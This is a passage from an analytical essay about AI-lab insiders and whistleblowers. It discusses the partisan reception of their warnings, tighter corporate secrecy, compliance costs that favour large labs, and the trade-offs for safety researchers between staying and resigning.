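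Politicians have added to the division. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Common Dreams (2026) reported that a Democratic candidate in Michigan cited whistleblowers' warnings as evidence against the companies. An insider's warning becomes easier for one party to dismiss the more often the other party uses it.

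But conservatives did not become less worried, so the warnings do not seem to have alienated them. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, which Trump's support for the industry or anger about data centres could each explain. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. People on the religious right and on the left signed the call for a ban that Transformer described, and several of the main bills in Congress have sponsors from both parties.

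### Prompting tighter secrecy

When a company's leaders feel betrayed, they tend to close the channels that critics used. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists, and the military exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests. In 2024, Joshua Achiam feared that leaks would get safety staff shut out of meetings. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

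Publicity has forced labs to disclose some information. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the exit agreements became public, and California now requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. Labs would guard their secrets from rivals and spies even if no employee ever complained. The greatest risk is to information that colleagues share only informally, because a law cannot make a manager speak freely in a meeting.

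### Favouring the largest labs

Rules that insiders ask for may be easiest for their own employers to follow. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 10%. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had this weakness, and so does any law that makes every developer wait for approval.

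Lawmakers can avoid most of the problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same $10 million would be less than 2% of revenue. A growing company would still face those costs once its revenue passed that threshold, but by then it could afford them. The objection is stronger against a pause. If every lab had to stop at its current level, the leaders would keep their lead for as long as the pause lasted, whatever their employees had intended.

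### Draining safety staff from the labs

In 2024 OpenAI lost many of its staff working on long-term risks. If the people most likely to object all leave, the next decision meets less resistance. Public resignations may also encourage others to leave.

When these researchers leave, the wider field loses less than the lab does, because many continue their work elsewhere, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic. But they can no longer see what their old employer is about to release.

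Inside knowledge is the best argument for staying at a lab. Evan Hubinger could describe the state of Anthropic's alignment research because he was leading it. Auditors need someone inside who knows which questions to ask, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's breach. Staff who remain can also refuse particular work, as Google's cloud engineers did in 2018.

Staying has risks too. A researcher has a financial reason to believe that her presence helps, even if, like the employees who warned OpenAI's executives, she has no real power. She could also be dismissed, as the three OpenAI researchers were.

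However, resigning is harder to reverse than staying, and a researcher who has left can rarely go back for evidence. That is a good reason to wait if her objections sometimes change a decision. It is a much weaker reason if they never do, or if she expects the lab's worst decision to come before she has decided whether to leave.
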